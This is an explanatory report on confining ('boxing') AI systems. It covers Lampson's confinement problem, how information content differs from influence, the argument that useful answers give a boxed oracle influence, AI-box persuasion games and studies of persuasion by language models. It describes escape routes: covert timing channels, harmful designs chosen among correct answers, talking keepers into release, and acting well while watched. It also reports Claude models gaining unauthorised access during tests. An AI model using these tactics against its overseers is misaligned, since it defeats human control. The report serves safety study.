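# The tradeoff between a confined AI's usefulness and the influence its answers give it

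## What a confined AI is and what its output channel carries

AI confinement means running an artificial intelligence system so that it can affect the outside world only through outputs that the people in charge permit. It is also called "boxing" or "containment", which Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) treat as synonyms in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. Confinement is a precaution for systems whose goals nobody has been able to check. It would let people study or use such a system while it has no means of acting on anything directly. Babcock and colleagues regard confinement as a stopgap, useful for testing AI until designers can make the system itself trustworthy.

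Between about 2000 and 2014, several writers on the risks of AI raised a problem that more secure confinement does not solve. A confined system can help people only through its answers, which help because people believe them and act on them. A system much cleverer than its readers could therefore choose its answers to influence what they believe and do. Restricting the answers reduces this danger, but it usually makes them less helpful too.

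A confined AI can be pictured as a computer in a sealed room with no network connection. A few people, its keepers, pass questions in through one slot in the wall and receive answers through another. They run the system, decide what to ask, and read or act on the answers. The answer slot is the output channel, the permitted route by which answers reach the keepers. Even a one-word answer can have effects far outside the room. If the keepers ask which of a thousand or so chemical compounds they should test against a disease, and the computer names one, a laboratory might make that compound and a patient might swallow it some weeks later.

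### Lampson's confinement problem

The term "confinement" comes from computer security, where it first had a narrower meaning. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that the data does not reach the program's owner. Forbidding the program to contact its owner is not enough, because the owner has to receive a bill for the service, and a program can be written to encode the customer's data in the amount.

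Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel: a route that the arrangement needs in order to work, and that can carry more than it should. Covert channels are routes that nobody intended for carrying information at all. A program that alternates between heavy computing and reading from disk changes the speed of the whole machine, for instance, and a second program on that machine can notice the changes and read them as a code. The signal may be faint, but Lampson pointed out that information theory supplies encodings that will get a message through however small the effect is, provided it is not zero. (Lampson also listed storage, such as a file that the owner can open later, and thought that fairly straightforward techniques would deal with it.)

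Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything that goes into both kinds of channel. For example, the customer would calculate the bill from the vendor's published prices, and the program could only accept or refuse it. Where this is impractical, one can instead limit how much information gets through. Suitably restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

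Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, later applied these terms to AI. In *The AI containment problem*, he describes a legitimate channel as something such as a text terminal, while a covert channel could be the processor's cooling fan, if the system can control it and use it to tap out Morse code. In the sealed room, the answer slot is the legitimate channel, and the time an answer takes to appear is a covert channel. It is a timing channel, which Shmatikov defines in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* as one that transmits information by when something happens, not by what happens.

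### From leaked secrets to influenced readers

The AI problem centers on a channel that Lampson's problem exempts, the program's output to its user. Lampson's confined program must not transmit information to any other program "except its caller", and the caller is the customer, who wants the output. Lampson did see that the output could do harm. He wrote that a program could injure a customer by failing to perform as advertised or by leaking information. He set the first injury aside because it had no general technical solution short of certifying the program, and because it at least left the customer with incorrect outputs as evidence for a claim, whereas a leak would generally leave no sign.

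Writers on AI took up a harsher form of the injury that Lampson had set aside. They worried about how an answer affects the caller who reads it. The caller is the only recipient, and no owner outside is waiting for stolen data. Lampson's consolation is also weaker here. A customer can point to a wrong sum, but keepers consult a superhuman system because it knows things they do not, so they may not be able to recognise a bad answer. Even an accurate answer may do the damage if the system picked it from several accurate ones for its effect. The "leak" here is influence, meaning a change in what keepers believe or do that results from the system's choice of output.

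The new meaning is already clear in a short dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky posted in July 2002 to SL4, a mailing list for discussion of superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the dialogue, which opens Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, one speaker proposes to keep an AI in sealed hardware with a single communications channel to its programmers. The other replies that the security of the box makes no difference, because "Humans are not secure." Yudkowsky (2002), in the follow-up message *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, adds that the AI "could hack into the surrounding humans mentally" whatever the digital and physical precautions. The risk is to the customer's own mind, rather than to the customer's data as in Lampson's problem.

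A fairly small group pursued the question, and discussion moved from SL4 to LessWrong, a web forum with many of the same participants. In October 2009 the philosopher David Chalmers spoke about a "leakproof singularity", in which developers would create superhuman AI only inside a simulated world sealed off from ours. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute spoke at the same event, according to an attendee's report, *The leakproof singularity* (2009). *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) then connected Chalmers's idea with Lampson's, defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem", and proposed a protocol for communicating with a confined system. The protocol was meant only to delay harm while people benefit from the system's intelligence.

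The Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford concentrated on systems that only answer questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the institute's founder, Nick Bostrom, with naming them "oracles", and describes a long treatment of their safety by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, from the institute's site, summarizes the view that oracles are "strictly safer than general AIs" but not particularly safe, since people are still vulnerable to traps and social engineering and may come to depend on the machine.

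### Holes in the wall and the permitted channel

LessWrong's *AI Boxing* divides the task of confining an AI into two challenges: stopping the system from interacting with the world, and stopping it from convincing someone to let it out. The first can fail because of a forgotten network cable or a flaw in the containment software. Babcock and colleagues looked at the major products for isolating a program from the rest of a computer and found that every one had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years. They also argue that disconnecting the network is not enough, because a system under test might still tamper with the tests, the monitoring software or the hardware it runs on.

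*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had left the test environments open to the internet. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four.

Even proper isolation leaves an AI's output channel open. Its operators deliberately leave it open because the system is useful only through its answers. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), a paper about designing AI systems that aim at their own shutdown, acknowledges that a sandboxed system that can answer its creators' questions may be unable to break out and yet be able to manipulate people into doing its bidding. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a perfect box, so that the system can affect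 the world only through its answers. They identify this remaining influence as the problem.

From here on, this report assumes that confinement is perfect. The software has no flaws, no signal escapes through the noise of the computer's fan, and the system affects the world only through its answers. No real installation meets this standard, but the assumption is useful because it gives confinement every advantage that engineering could provide. Any problem that remains must lie in the answers or in the people who read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume a perfect box, and they treat the system inside it as arbitrarily intelligent, reasoning that a method that works in the hardest case will also work in easier ones. Even perfect confinement doesn't remove every covert channel, however. If the operators can see when an answer arrives, its timing can also carry information.

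### Oracles, bits and the size of an influence

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the word for a boxed AI with a single output channel, but an oracle need not be confined, because confinement depends on how people run a system rather than on what it does. A question-answering program on the open internet is an unconfined oracle, while a simulated society that researchers only watch is confined but answers no questions. The computer in the sealed room is a confined oracle.

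The information in an oracle's answer is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two possibilities, so an answer that can only be "yes" or "no" carries one bit. Two such answers allow four combinations and three allow eight, so an answer of k bits is one of 2^k possible messages, and a choice among N options carries log₂ N bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of a question with 1,024 possible answers. Since 1,024 is 2^10, the answer carries ten bits. An oracle that names one chemical compound from a list of 1,024 therefore gives its keepers as much information as ten yes/no answers that each cut the list in half.

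Ordinary prose can carry far more information. A page of 2,000 characters, using only the 26 letters and the space, could in principle carry about 9,500 bits. Most strings of that length are gibberish, but even if readable English carries only one bit per character, the system can choose among 2^2000 different pages, a number with more than 600 digits.

The count of possible messages has to include everything about an answer that the keepers can observe. If the slip may say only "yes" or "no", but the system chooses in which of 32 minutes to deliver it and the keepers note the time, they can receive 64 distinguishable messages. The channel then carries six bits instead of one.

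Influence needs a different measure, because it concerns what happens to the reader. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal one. It begins with the probabilities of what a person will do, and of the state of affairs that will follow, when the person acts by default. It then compares them with the same probabilities after a message m. The influence of the message is the distance between the two distributions,

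‖J_m − J_0‖_TV

where J_m describes actions and consequences given the message and J_0 is the baseline. The subscript stands for total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. Say that the keepers would have approved a drug trial with a probability of 30 per cent, and that after reading the answer they approve it with a probability of 80 per cent. If the answer changes nothing else, its influence is 0.5. A message that leaves everything as it was scores 0, and one that turns certain refusal into certain approval scores 1.

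The measure does not account for the AI's motive. A true report that the drug works and a lie to the same effect both score 0.5 if they sway the keepers equally. This is a problem for anyone who wants to limit influence and keep the benefit, because good advice that people follow also counts as influence.

Small influences can also add up. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* defines a boxing protocol as a rule that admits only messages whose influence stays under a cap, ε. One of its theorems, headed "Boxing bounds a parameter, not the loss", limits the harm done through the channel over time to ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight the person gives each step relative to the one before it. If γ is 0.9, the limit is a hundred times the cap on a single message. This limit covers the whole loss from using the system only if the person always acts in the way that would have been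 best for them without it.

The number of bits in an answer does not determine its influence. If the keepers ask whether to evacuate a city, and would have stayed put without advice, a one-bit "yes" that they trust has an influence close to 1. Several thousand bits of random digits may have none. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that Lampson's original problem has the same feature, because capping the bits a confined program leaks need not cap the harm when the program can reason about which fact would do the most damage. A shorter answer does leave the system fewer messages to choose from, but how much influence that removes depends on what the keepers have asked and what they will do with each reply.

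## The argument that a useful answer gives the system influence

Writers on AI risk have often argued that no channel out of a confined system can be both useful and harmless, usually in a paragraph or two while making another point. Together, these passages form an argument with four premises.

1. An answer is useful only if it changes what the keepers believe or do.
2. Several answers would satisfy the keepers, so the system has a free choice among them.
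3. The system foresees the effects of each of those answers better than the keepers can.
4. The system prefers some outcomes that the keepers would reject.

If all four hold, every useful channel gives the system influence that the keepers cannot vet. They may be able to confirm that an answer does what they asked for, but they cannot tell why the system gave that answer rather than another that would have worked equally well, or what will happen if they act on it.

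A system "prefers" one outcome to another, in the sense used here, if its procedure for selecting answers favours those that lead to the first, much as a chess program favours moves that lead to a win. The word implies nothing about feelings. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge sketched an early version of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, and he had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's time, "helpful advice" to the jailers would bring about the prisoner's release.

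### A thousand correct answers

Suppose the keepers ask for a new drug molecule that blocks a particular enzyme, passes a list of toxicity tests and is simple enough for an ordinary laboratory to make. The system finds 1,000 designs that meet every condition, and prints one. The conditions exclude a vast number of other molecules, but they do not favour any of the 1,000 over the rest. Requiring a correct answer therefore still leaves the system with log₂ 1,000, or about ten, bits of free choice.

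The harm the system can do with ten bits depends on how the thousand designs differ. Suppose five of them damage patients' fertility after ten years, which no test on the list would detect. If the keepers chose a design at random, they would have a 0.5 per cent chance of getting one of the five. A system that preferred the damage would give them one every time. That makes the harm 200 times as likely and uses log₂ 200, or about 7.6, of the ten bits. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls such dangers "poison pills", which a superhuman system could hide in brilliant technology where nobody would find them.

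However, if none of the thousand designs harms fertility, the system cannot harm fertility by picking among them. It can only choose the worst acceptable design when its keepers expect a typical one. An extra test therefore helps only to the extent that it removes bad designs. A test that cuts the list to 500 takes away one bit of the system's choice, but if all five harmful designs pass, the system can still cause the same harm with the same certainty.

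Most answers give the system more choice than this. If each design has eight equally good methods of manufacture and the system describes one, that choice adds three bits. The dose, the order of the paragraphs and the choice of which risks to mention all add to the total, and keepers who ask twenty such questions give the system that total twenty times.

An innocuous preference can also lead a system to pick a harmful answer. In the LessWrong thread *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a participant imagines a system whose builders want answers that are technically correct and, among the correct ones, cheap. The system says that a disease will not go away. The person who hears this dies by suicide, which makes the answer true and saves the cost of a cure. Nobody gave the system a goal of hurting anyone, but its rule for choosing among correct answers took no account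 of what the answer would do to the person who heard it.

### Acting through the person who asks

A system can gain influence through its answers without lying or persuading anyone. Michael Wilson made this point on the SL4 mailing list in December 2005. Wilson had been studying how to build an oracle and thought it looked much easier than Yudkowsky's proposals for "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are reliably humane, but still considered an oracle "a tremendously dangerous thing to have around". Anyone who asks it for a plan of action lets it "optimise reality to the maximum degree permitted by using you as intermediary". A plan is useful because somebody carries it out, and that person takes the actions the oracle cannot take itself. Wilson added that this brings back, in only slightly weaker form, the problem of getting a machine to understand what people intend.

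In *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) quoted these objections and replied to them. He wrote that he had no settled opinion on oracles, but that they were attractive because their goal seemed easier to specify. The goal might be to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using specified circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. He was comparing this with telling an AI to remake the world according to what humanity would want on reflection, which is much harder to write down. An oracle could supply drugs to cure cancer, or advice on how to build a more ambitious AI.

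Bostrom's specification mostly constrains how the oracle computes. It guards against what he called crude failure modes, such as an oracle that turns the universe into computing hardware to improve its answer. It does much less to address Wilson's worry. The ten pages it allows can hold roughly 20,000 bits of readable English, and its "most accurate" criterion can rank statements of fact but not plans or drugs. Each of the thousand designs is a perfectly accurate answer to a request for a molecule that meets the conditions, and the specification does not determine which one the oracle gives.

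Bostrom's other reply, which holds up better, compared an oracle with the likely alternative. He granted that somebody would have to limit who may ask questions, and that an unwise asker might ask dangerous ones. But he argued that the same unwise people would presumably otherwise build a world-transforming AI directly, and that it might be easier to persuade them to ask a few sensible questions first. Wilson held a similar view. He thought it "hopelessly naive" to make an oracle publicly available, because some fool would soon ask it how to build a self-improving AI for personal ends, but he expected an oracle used in secret by careful researchers to reduce the risk overall. Both assumed that an oracle would influence its users but did not think this made it worthless.

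*Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) disputes a different assumption, that a system which only answers questions needs no goals. It argues that very few of the possible responses to a hard question are good answers, so to find one a system has to search hard, gather information and choose among ways of thinking about the problem. People overlook this because telling someone the time feels effortless, even though it relies on a brain and a watch that took a great deal of earlier work to fit to the task. An oracle therefore contains a powerful selection process, whether or not anyone calls what it selects for a goal. Yudkowsky then asks whether the oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers, and whether it cares about them as its users would.

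Each answer to those two questions raises a problem. If the oracle ignores consequences, it leaves them to people, who Yudkowsky thinks already struggle to control the technologies they invent themselves. If it weighs consequences by a different standard from theirs, the third and fourth premises are both true of it. If it weighs them just as its users would, its builders have already solved the problem the oracle was supposed to let them avoid.

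The essay also considers an oracle with the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers. Yudkowsky objects that a spinning hard drive shifts nearby objects by the width of a neutron and that chaotic physics can magnify such shifts, so no physical machine could meet the goal. This objection applies only to one careless wording of the goal. The exemption for answers is a more lasting problem, because "answering questions the way the programmers meant them" is not a category that already exists in nature for a machine to find. Yudkowsky does not claim that an oracle is impossible to build, and he adds in the comments that every year or so he returns to Bostrom's idea and asks how much safety it would add.

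*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the longest treatment from this period, also takes a middle position, finding "considerable challenges" even with oracles. Its companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, still gives a reason to prefer them. Libertarians and communists would want to put different values into an AI that acts for itself, but they would agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. A safe oracle should therefore be far simpler to specify, since nobody has to write down a whole system of values.

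This seems right for questions that have one correct answer, but it is less convincing for the drug. A thousand designs would be equally accurate answers, and a group that cares most about price will want a different one from a group that cares most about avoiding side effects. An oracle has to know what its owners value to reliably pick the design they would like best, so the disagreements between libertarians and communists matter again when it chooses among equally accurate answers.

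### What would make each premise false

The premise about usefulness is the hardest to deny, provided that it applies to the channel as a whole and not to every single answer. A surgeon whose scan confirms the planned operation does what she would have done anyway. The scan was still worth having, because a different result would have stopped her. Decision theory puts the value of a channel as

V = Σ_m P(m) · max_a E[u | a, m] − max_a E[u | a]

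where m runs over the possible answers, a over the actions open to the keepers, and u measures how well things turn out for them. The first term is what they can expect if they choose their action after seeing the answer, and the second is what they can expect without it. If the same action is best whatever the answer, the two terms are equal and V is zero. (Someone who wants knowledge for its own sake can count it in u, but then the answer is useful because it changes a belief.)

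Keepers can protect themselves by ignoring all of the system's advice, but then the advice is useless to them. A more sensible policy is to ignore some of it. Suppose they follow good advice with probability g and harmful advice with probability h. Ignoring half of all answers at random sets both at 0.5, which halves both the danger and the usefulness. To do better, they need to tell good advice from bad. They might achieve g = 0.9 and h = 0.1 in trials with ordinary bad advice. But that 0.1 is an average over the harmful answers in the trials, and a system that can foresee the keepers' reactions would give them the harmful answer they are most likely to accept. How high h could go against such a system is an empirical question. Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, in which a person played the AI, were an early, informal attempt to answer it.

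The system has no free choice when the keepers would accept only one answer. They can sometimes arrange this by adding a condition, such as asking for the lightest molecule that passes the tests instead of any molecule that passes. This works only if they can recognise the lightest one. If they cannot tell whether a lighter molecule exists, the system can present any molecule that passes as the lightest. The size of the free choice depends on how many answers the keepers would accept, not on how many are true. For example, the population of Lagos in 2080 will be a single number, but today the keepers would accept any figure in a wide range.

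Factoring a large number meets the stricter standard. Every whole number above one has exactly one set of prime factors, so if the system must list them in order of size, only one answer is correct. The keepers can verify it by checking that each factor is prime and multiplying them together. The system can choose only whether and when to answer. Few requests constrain the system this much. For other requests, limiting the answer to k bits limits the system's free choice to at most k bits but doesn't remove it.

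The premise about foresight fails where keepers can check an answer for everything they care about, including what it will lead to. Mathematics comes closest to allowing this. The *AI boxing* article from Arbital, a reference site that LessWrong has since taken over, suggests that people might safely extract one kind of information from a boxed AI: reliable confirmation that a theorem they specified in advance follows from the standard axioms of set theory. The keepers choose the theorem, and a simple filter can check the proof and pass on only the verdict. A drug is much harder to check. The keepers can measure whether it blocks the enzyme, but they don't know what effects it will have in ten years.

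Random testing helps with part of this. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking only questions that people could solve for themselves given enough time, then exhaustively checking a random sample of, for example, a thousand answers. The keepers should draw the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it cannot behave well only on the tests. If all thousand are right, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of its answers are wrong. This is good evidence against frequent lying but weaker evidence against a single lie on an important occasion, and it does not show how the system chooses among correct answers. An oracle that always picked one of the five harmful designs would pass, because each of them meets the keepers' conditions.

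The last premise is false of a system that has no goals about what happens after it answers. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this possibility in a phone call and a series of emails in May 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and major donor to the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discuss a two-line program in which one line calculates a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, and the other prints it. If the program's prediction method were as good as a human's, and it had better hardware and more data, it would be very powerful, and Karnofsky saw no reason it would need any goal beyond the calculation.

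Tallinn had two answers. The first was that a system may have goals that its builders did not think of as goals, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true. The second was that it takes very little to turn a predictor into something that acts. Tallinn imagined a trivial "master" program that keeps asking the oracle which data to send over the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Perfect confinement would cut that program's connection, but a keeper could still repeatedly ask for the best next step and take it, with much the same effect.

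Karnofsky also compared the system to Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. Unlike the two-line program, which predicts the consequences of an action the user proposes, Google Maps selects a route from a great many after the user names a destination. Few people worry about that selection because the rule behind it is simple and they can inspect the whole route. A superhuman planner might use a rule that is not simple and return plans that users cannot fully inspect. The argument from influence is therefore much weaker against a pure predictor than against a system that returns plans, but much of the usefulness people hope for would come from the plans.

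Even if the two-line program has no preferences, someone can misuse it. Karnofsky agreed that it would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about the program itself. Wilson feared the same kind of misuse of the public oracle, and no change to the system's motives can remove that risk. Later designs such as the counterfactual oracle, which earns its reward only when nobody reads its answer, also address the system's stake in the outcome but not the user's intentions.

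### Some influence, or enough for a disaster

People use the same slogans for two different conclusions. The weak conclusion is that any useful channel lets some influence through, which follows from usefulness and free choice alone. The strong conclusion is that any useful channel lets through enough influence for the system to bring about a disaster. The four premises do not establish the strong conclusion, because none of them is about how much influence passes.

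The weak conclusion is that any restriction that lets the keepers benefit from the system's answers also leaves the system some influence, and so may let it do some harm. The strong conclusion is that every restriction that leaves a benefit worth having also lets the system cause a disaster through its answers. This requires the further premise that, as the keepers tighten the restriction, the benefit disappears before the danger of disaster does. Similarly, nearly every drug that has an effect has side effects, but it does not follow that every effective dose is lethal. Pharmacologists measure the effective dose and the harmful dose and compare them.

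That extra premise is false for some requests. Suppose the keepers have 1,000 compounds that their chemists have already approved for trials, and they ask the system which to test first. Its answer carries about ten bits, just as when it designed a new molecule. But now the worst it can do with a single answer is name a compound the chemists were already willing to test. A good pick could save years of work, and a bad one wastes the cost of a trial. Thousands of such picks might add up to something more serious, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that even an oracle limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" could push human development in particular directions through the content of its answers. Whether it could push far enough to cause a disaster depends on what people ask and how they respond.

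The claim that restrictions are self-defeating, because whatever makes a system safe also makes it useless, relies on the strong conclusion. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that conclusion most plainly. It begins with a computer under a dozen metres of concrete, which is "safe, but useless". Yudkowsky and Soares then let the AI talk to one person, Alice, in the hope that it will produce miraculous new technology through her. They argue that Alice will almost certainly have to do many things she does not fully understand, and that the AI can then act on the world through her. This does not depend on the AI persuading her, they say, although they think a sufficiently smart one probably could. In their view, people lose the safety once they let the AI affect the world in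 order to make use of it.

This is persuasive for the use they describe. Someone who builds a machine she cannot understand, to a design from a system she cannot trust, has given up most of her means of limiting the harm. But the example assumes a very demanding use, while the conclusion covers any use. Arbital's article is more explicit about how much benefit it requires. It describes the central difficulty of boxing as finding a channel that cannot manipulate the operators but still carries information "relevant enough to be pivotal or game-changing". Its theorem-checking oracle falls short because nobody knows how to save the world with a list of proved theorems, though a mathematician might value the list highly. Whether the tradeoff looks hopeless or manageable depends partly on how much benefit people insist on.

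The system's capability also matters, as the history of Chalmers's "leakproof singularity" shows. In *The Singularity*, which followed the 2009 talk, Chalmers (2010) imagined generations of systems designing better successors inside a sealed simulation while people outside watched to see whether they were benign. Chalmers almost immediately conceded that a truly leakproof version is "impossible, or at least pointless". A system must have some effect on us to be useful or even interesting, and information leaves the simulation as soon as anyone observes it. This is the weak conclusion, and it holds here even though nobody has asked the system a question.

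Chalmers then argued that AI++, his label for a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, could work out from human psychology what to say in order to get out. Even if it could not communicate with its makers, access to human texts could let it behave so that anyone watching would release it. Chalmers therefore wanted to keep information from leaking in as well. He proposed that people not talk to the system or give it texts about themselves, and that they design its world with as few telltale quirks as possible. These measures limit the system's foresight, since it cannot easily tailor its output to an audience it knows nothing about. They also make it less useful, because a system that knows nothing about human bodies will not be much help with human diseases.

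He thought the prospects were better with earlier systems, including those only somewhat more intelligent than humans. With these, it was reasonable to expect at least an initial period when people could observe without giving up control, and the method would almost certainly be safer than building AI with a physical body. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives a similar response to people who see no point in boxing a system that could talk its way out: "Precautions are useful, even if they are imperfect."

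Chalmers meant the simulation to be temporary. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he was unsure about Yampolskiy's view that people should never release a confined AI, even one they have reason to think benign. He thought someone would probably build an unconfined system eventually, and that it would be better if the first were benign. On this plan, the keepers mainly want to learn whether the confined system is safe to release. They are asking for far less than a cure for cancer, but the information reaches them through the same channel. They judge the system by watching behaviour that it selects, and a system that has worked out that it is being watched could select whatever behaviour would get it released.

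## Evidence on how far words alone can move the people who read them

Keepers who suspect that a system is hostile can read its answers sceptically, but nobody has measured how many harmful answers would still get past them if the system was smarter than them in every way. The existing evidence is indirect. It comes from people who play a confined AI, language models that argue about politics, and chess players who take advice from liars.

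### Three releases in five games

In 2002 Yudkowsky kept meeting people who could not imagine a confined AI persuading them by text to release it, so he offered to play the AI. A volunteer "gatekeeper" would talk to him over private text chat for at least two hours and win a small sum for keeping him confined until the end. Yudkowsky named the first two gatekeepers as Nathan Russell and David McFadzean. Russell stood to win $10 and McFadzean $20, but both let him out.

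Yudkowsky wrote down the rules after these two games, and they heavily favour the gatekeeper. The AI player may lie but may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and a release obtained by a trick does not count. The gatekeeper may drop out of character, ignore good arguments and keep refusing. One rule, reproduced in the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, limits what the game can test. The AI does not win by getting the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint of a machine that a real AI could use to escape. A gatekeeper who trusted a harmful drug design would therefore not lose the game by doing so, even though the AI would have achieved its aim.

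*Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes three more games, which Yudkowsky played after people began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. With the two earlier games, that makes three releases in five. Both gatekeepers in the earlier games posted about them to the mailing list, which supports his account of those results. For the later three, the main record is Yudkowsky's own, though *AI-box experiment* quotes Russell Wallace, one of the gatekeepers who held out. Wallace took the possibility of release seriously but was never close to agreeing.

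Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations, explaining that people would read a transcript, decide they would not have fallen for it, and go on believing themselves immune. He has a point, because a player picks arguments to suit one gatekeeper, and another reader may find them weak. But secrecy also keeps readers from learning why the gatekeepers gave in. The gatekeepers knew that no dangerous machine would get out, so one of them might have decided that a win for the AI would draw useful attention to the risks of AI, which would not sway the keeper of a real system. Hal Finney, a member of the list, asked at the time what the gatekeepers had imagined would follow from a release. He proposed that third parties question future gatekeepers in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how committed they were.

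Five games are too few to establish a success rate. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases out of five would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. But they were people interested enough in the argument to want a game. Yudkowsky described a more modest aim, which was to show people that they are wrong when they say nothing could convince them. One sincere release is enough to show that about one person, and it means that other people's inability to imagine being persuaded is a poor guarantee that they won't be.

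### Repetitions by other players

Others have since played the game, with mixed results. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing* article, Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times, with no time limit, and won many but not all of the games. Corwin approached his gatekeepers, so they were less self-selected than Yudkowsky's.

Tuxedage (2013), in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports winning one game as the AI against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. Tuxedage had changed the rules to require the gatekeeper to read and consider every argument, and someone who read the log confirmed that both players followed the rules. When a reader later asked whether releasing the AI still seemed right, SoundLogic said that, after a fair bit of thought, it did not, and described the conversation as having induced a sort of phase. Requiring gatekeepers to wait a few days before acting on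 a decision might have prevented the release. Tuxedage lost one game before this one and two after it, and regarded wins by the AI as the exception.

At least one log of a win by the AI player has been published. pinkgothic (2015) released it with the gatekeeper's consent in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*. Before the game, the gatekeeper put the chance of losing to pinkgothic at zero and the chance of losing to a real question-answering AI at 25 per cent. pinkgothic, who also expected the AI to lose, played a friendly system that wanted to help people and longed to get out. The gatekeeper controlled the pace for most of the session and still gave in. pinkgothic thought afterwards that the gatekeeper's commitment to the role had helped, because it made it harder to step out of character and refuse. One reader responded as Yudkowsky had predicted, saying that they would never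 have given in if they had been worried about the AI, but concluded that somebody would.

In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, LessWrong user datawitch describes starting a game certain of winning, then releasing the AI, played by a housemate, after about four hours. No money was at stake. Datawitch notes that a real keeper might have to resist for eight hours every working day. In the comments, another former gatekeeper wondered how many people win "predictably" and never write it up. Some losing AI players have published accounts, including *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, in which the gatekeeper found the game uninteresting. But a gatekeeper who typed "no" for two hours has little to write about, so the published games probably overstate how often the AI wins.

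### What language models do to political opinions

Unlike the games, experiments on persuasion by language models have large samples and comparison groups. The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. Across three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 British adults took part in text conversations with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A typical exchange lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The average effect across the conditions was 9.4 points.

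Some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. The message moved them 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved participants 2.9 and 3.6 points more, so taking away the model's chance to reply removes about a third of the effect. But 200 words of English still contain roughly 1,200 bits, at one bit per character, so these figures don't show how much influence answers of a few bits would have.

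A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

One of the experiments incidentally measured how much a free choice among acceptable answers adds to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Picking one of 12 replies uses about 3.6 bits, or roughly 25 bits over seven turns. This selection raised the average effect from 7.3 points to about 9.6 for two openly available models, but added only about 0.6 points for the commercial models. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies are more consistent, which would give the selector less variety to choose from.

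Supplying more information also made the models more persuasive. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which produced an average shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points. The study didn't randomise the number of claims separately from the strategies' other features, so this is only an association, but it suggests that limiting the length of answers would make them less persuasive. Shorter answers would also be much less useful, since facts and evidence are what a keeper usually wants from an oracle.

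The extra facts were less reliable. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to rely on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive settings they found would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they initially disagreed, but that 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate.

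The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Keepers who checked facts would catch errors, which is worth doing for other reasons, but a system that made only true statements, chosen for their effect, might lose very little influence over them.

These shifts also have a rough translation into the measure of influence that runs from 0 to 1. On a 100-point scale, the difference between two averages can never exceed 100 times the total variation distance between the two sets of ratings:

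|E_m[x] − E_0[x]| ≤ 100 · ‖J_m − J_0‖_TV

Here x is a person's final rating, and J_m and J_0 describe the ratings with and without the conversation. A shift of 15.9 points therefore means an influence of at least 0.16 on people's ratings, though it doesn't measure the influence on what they would do afterward.

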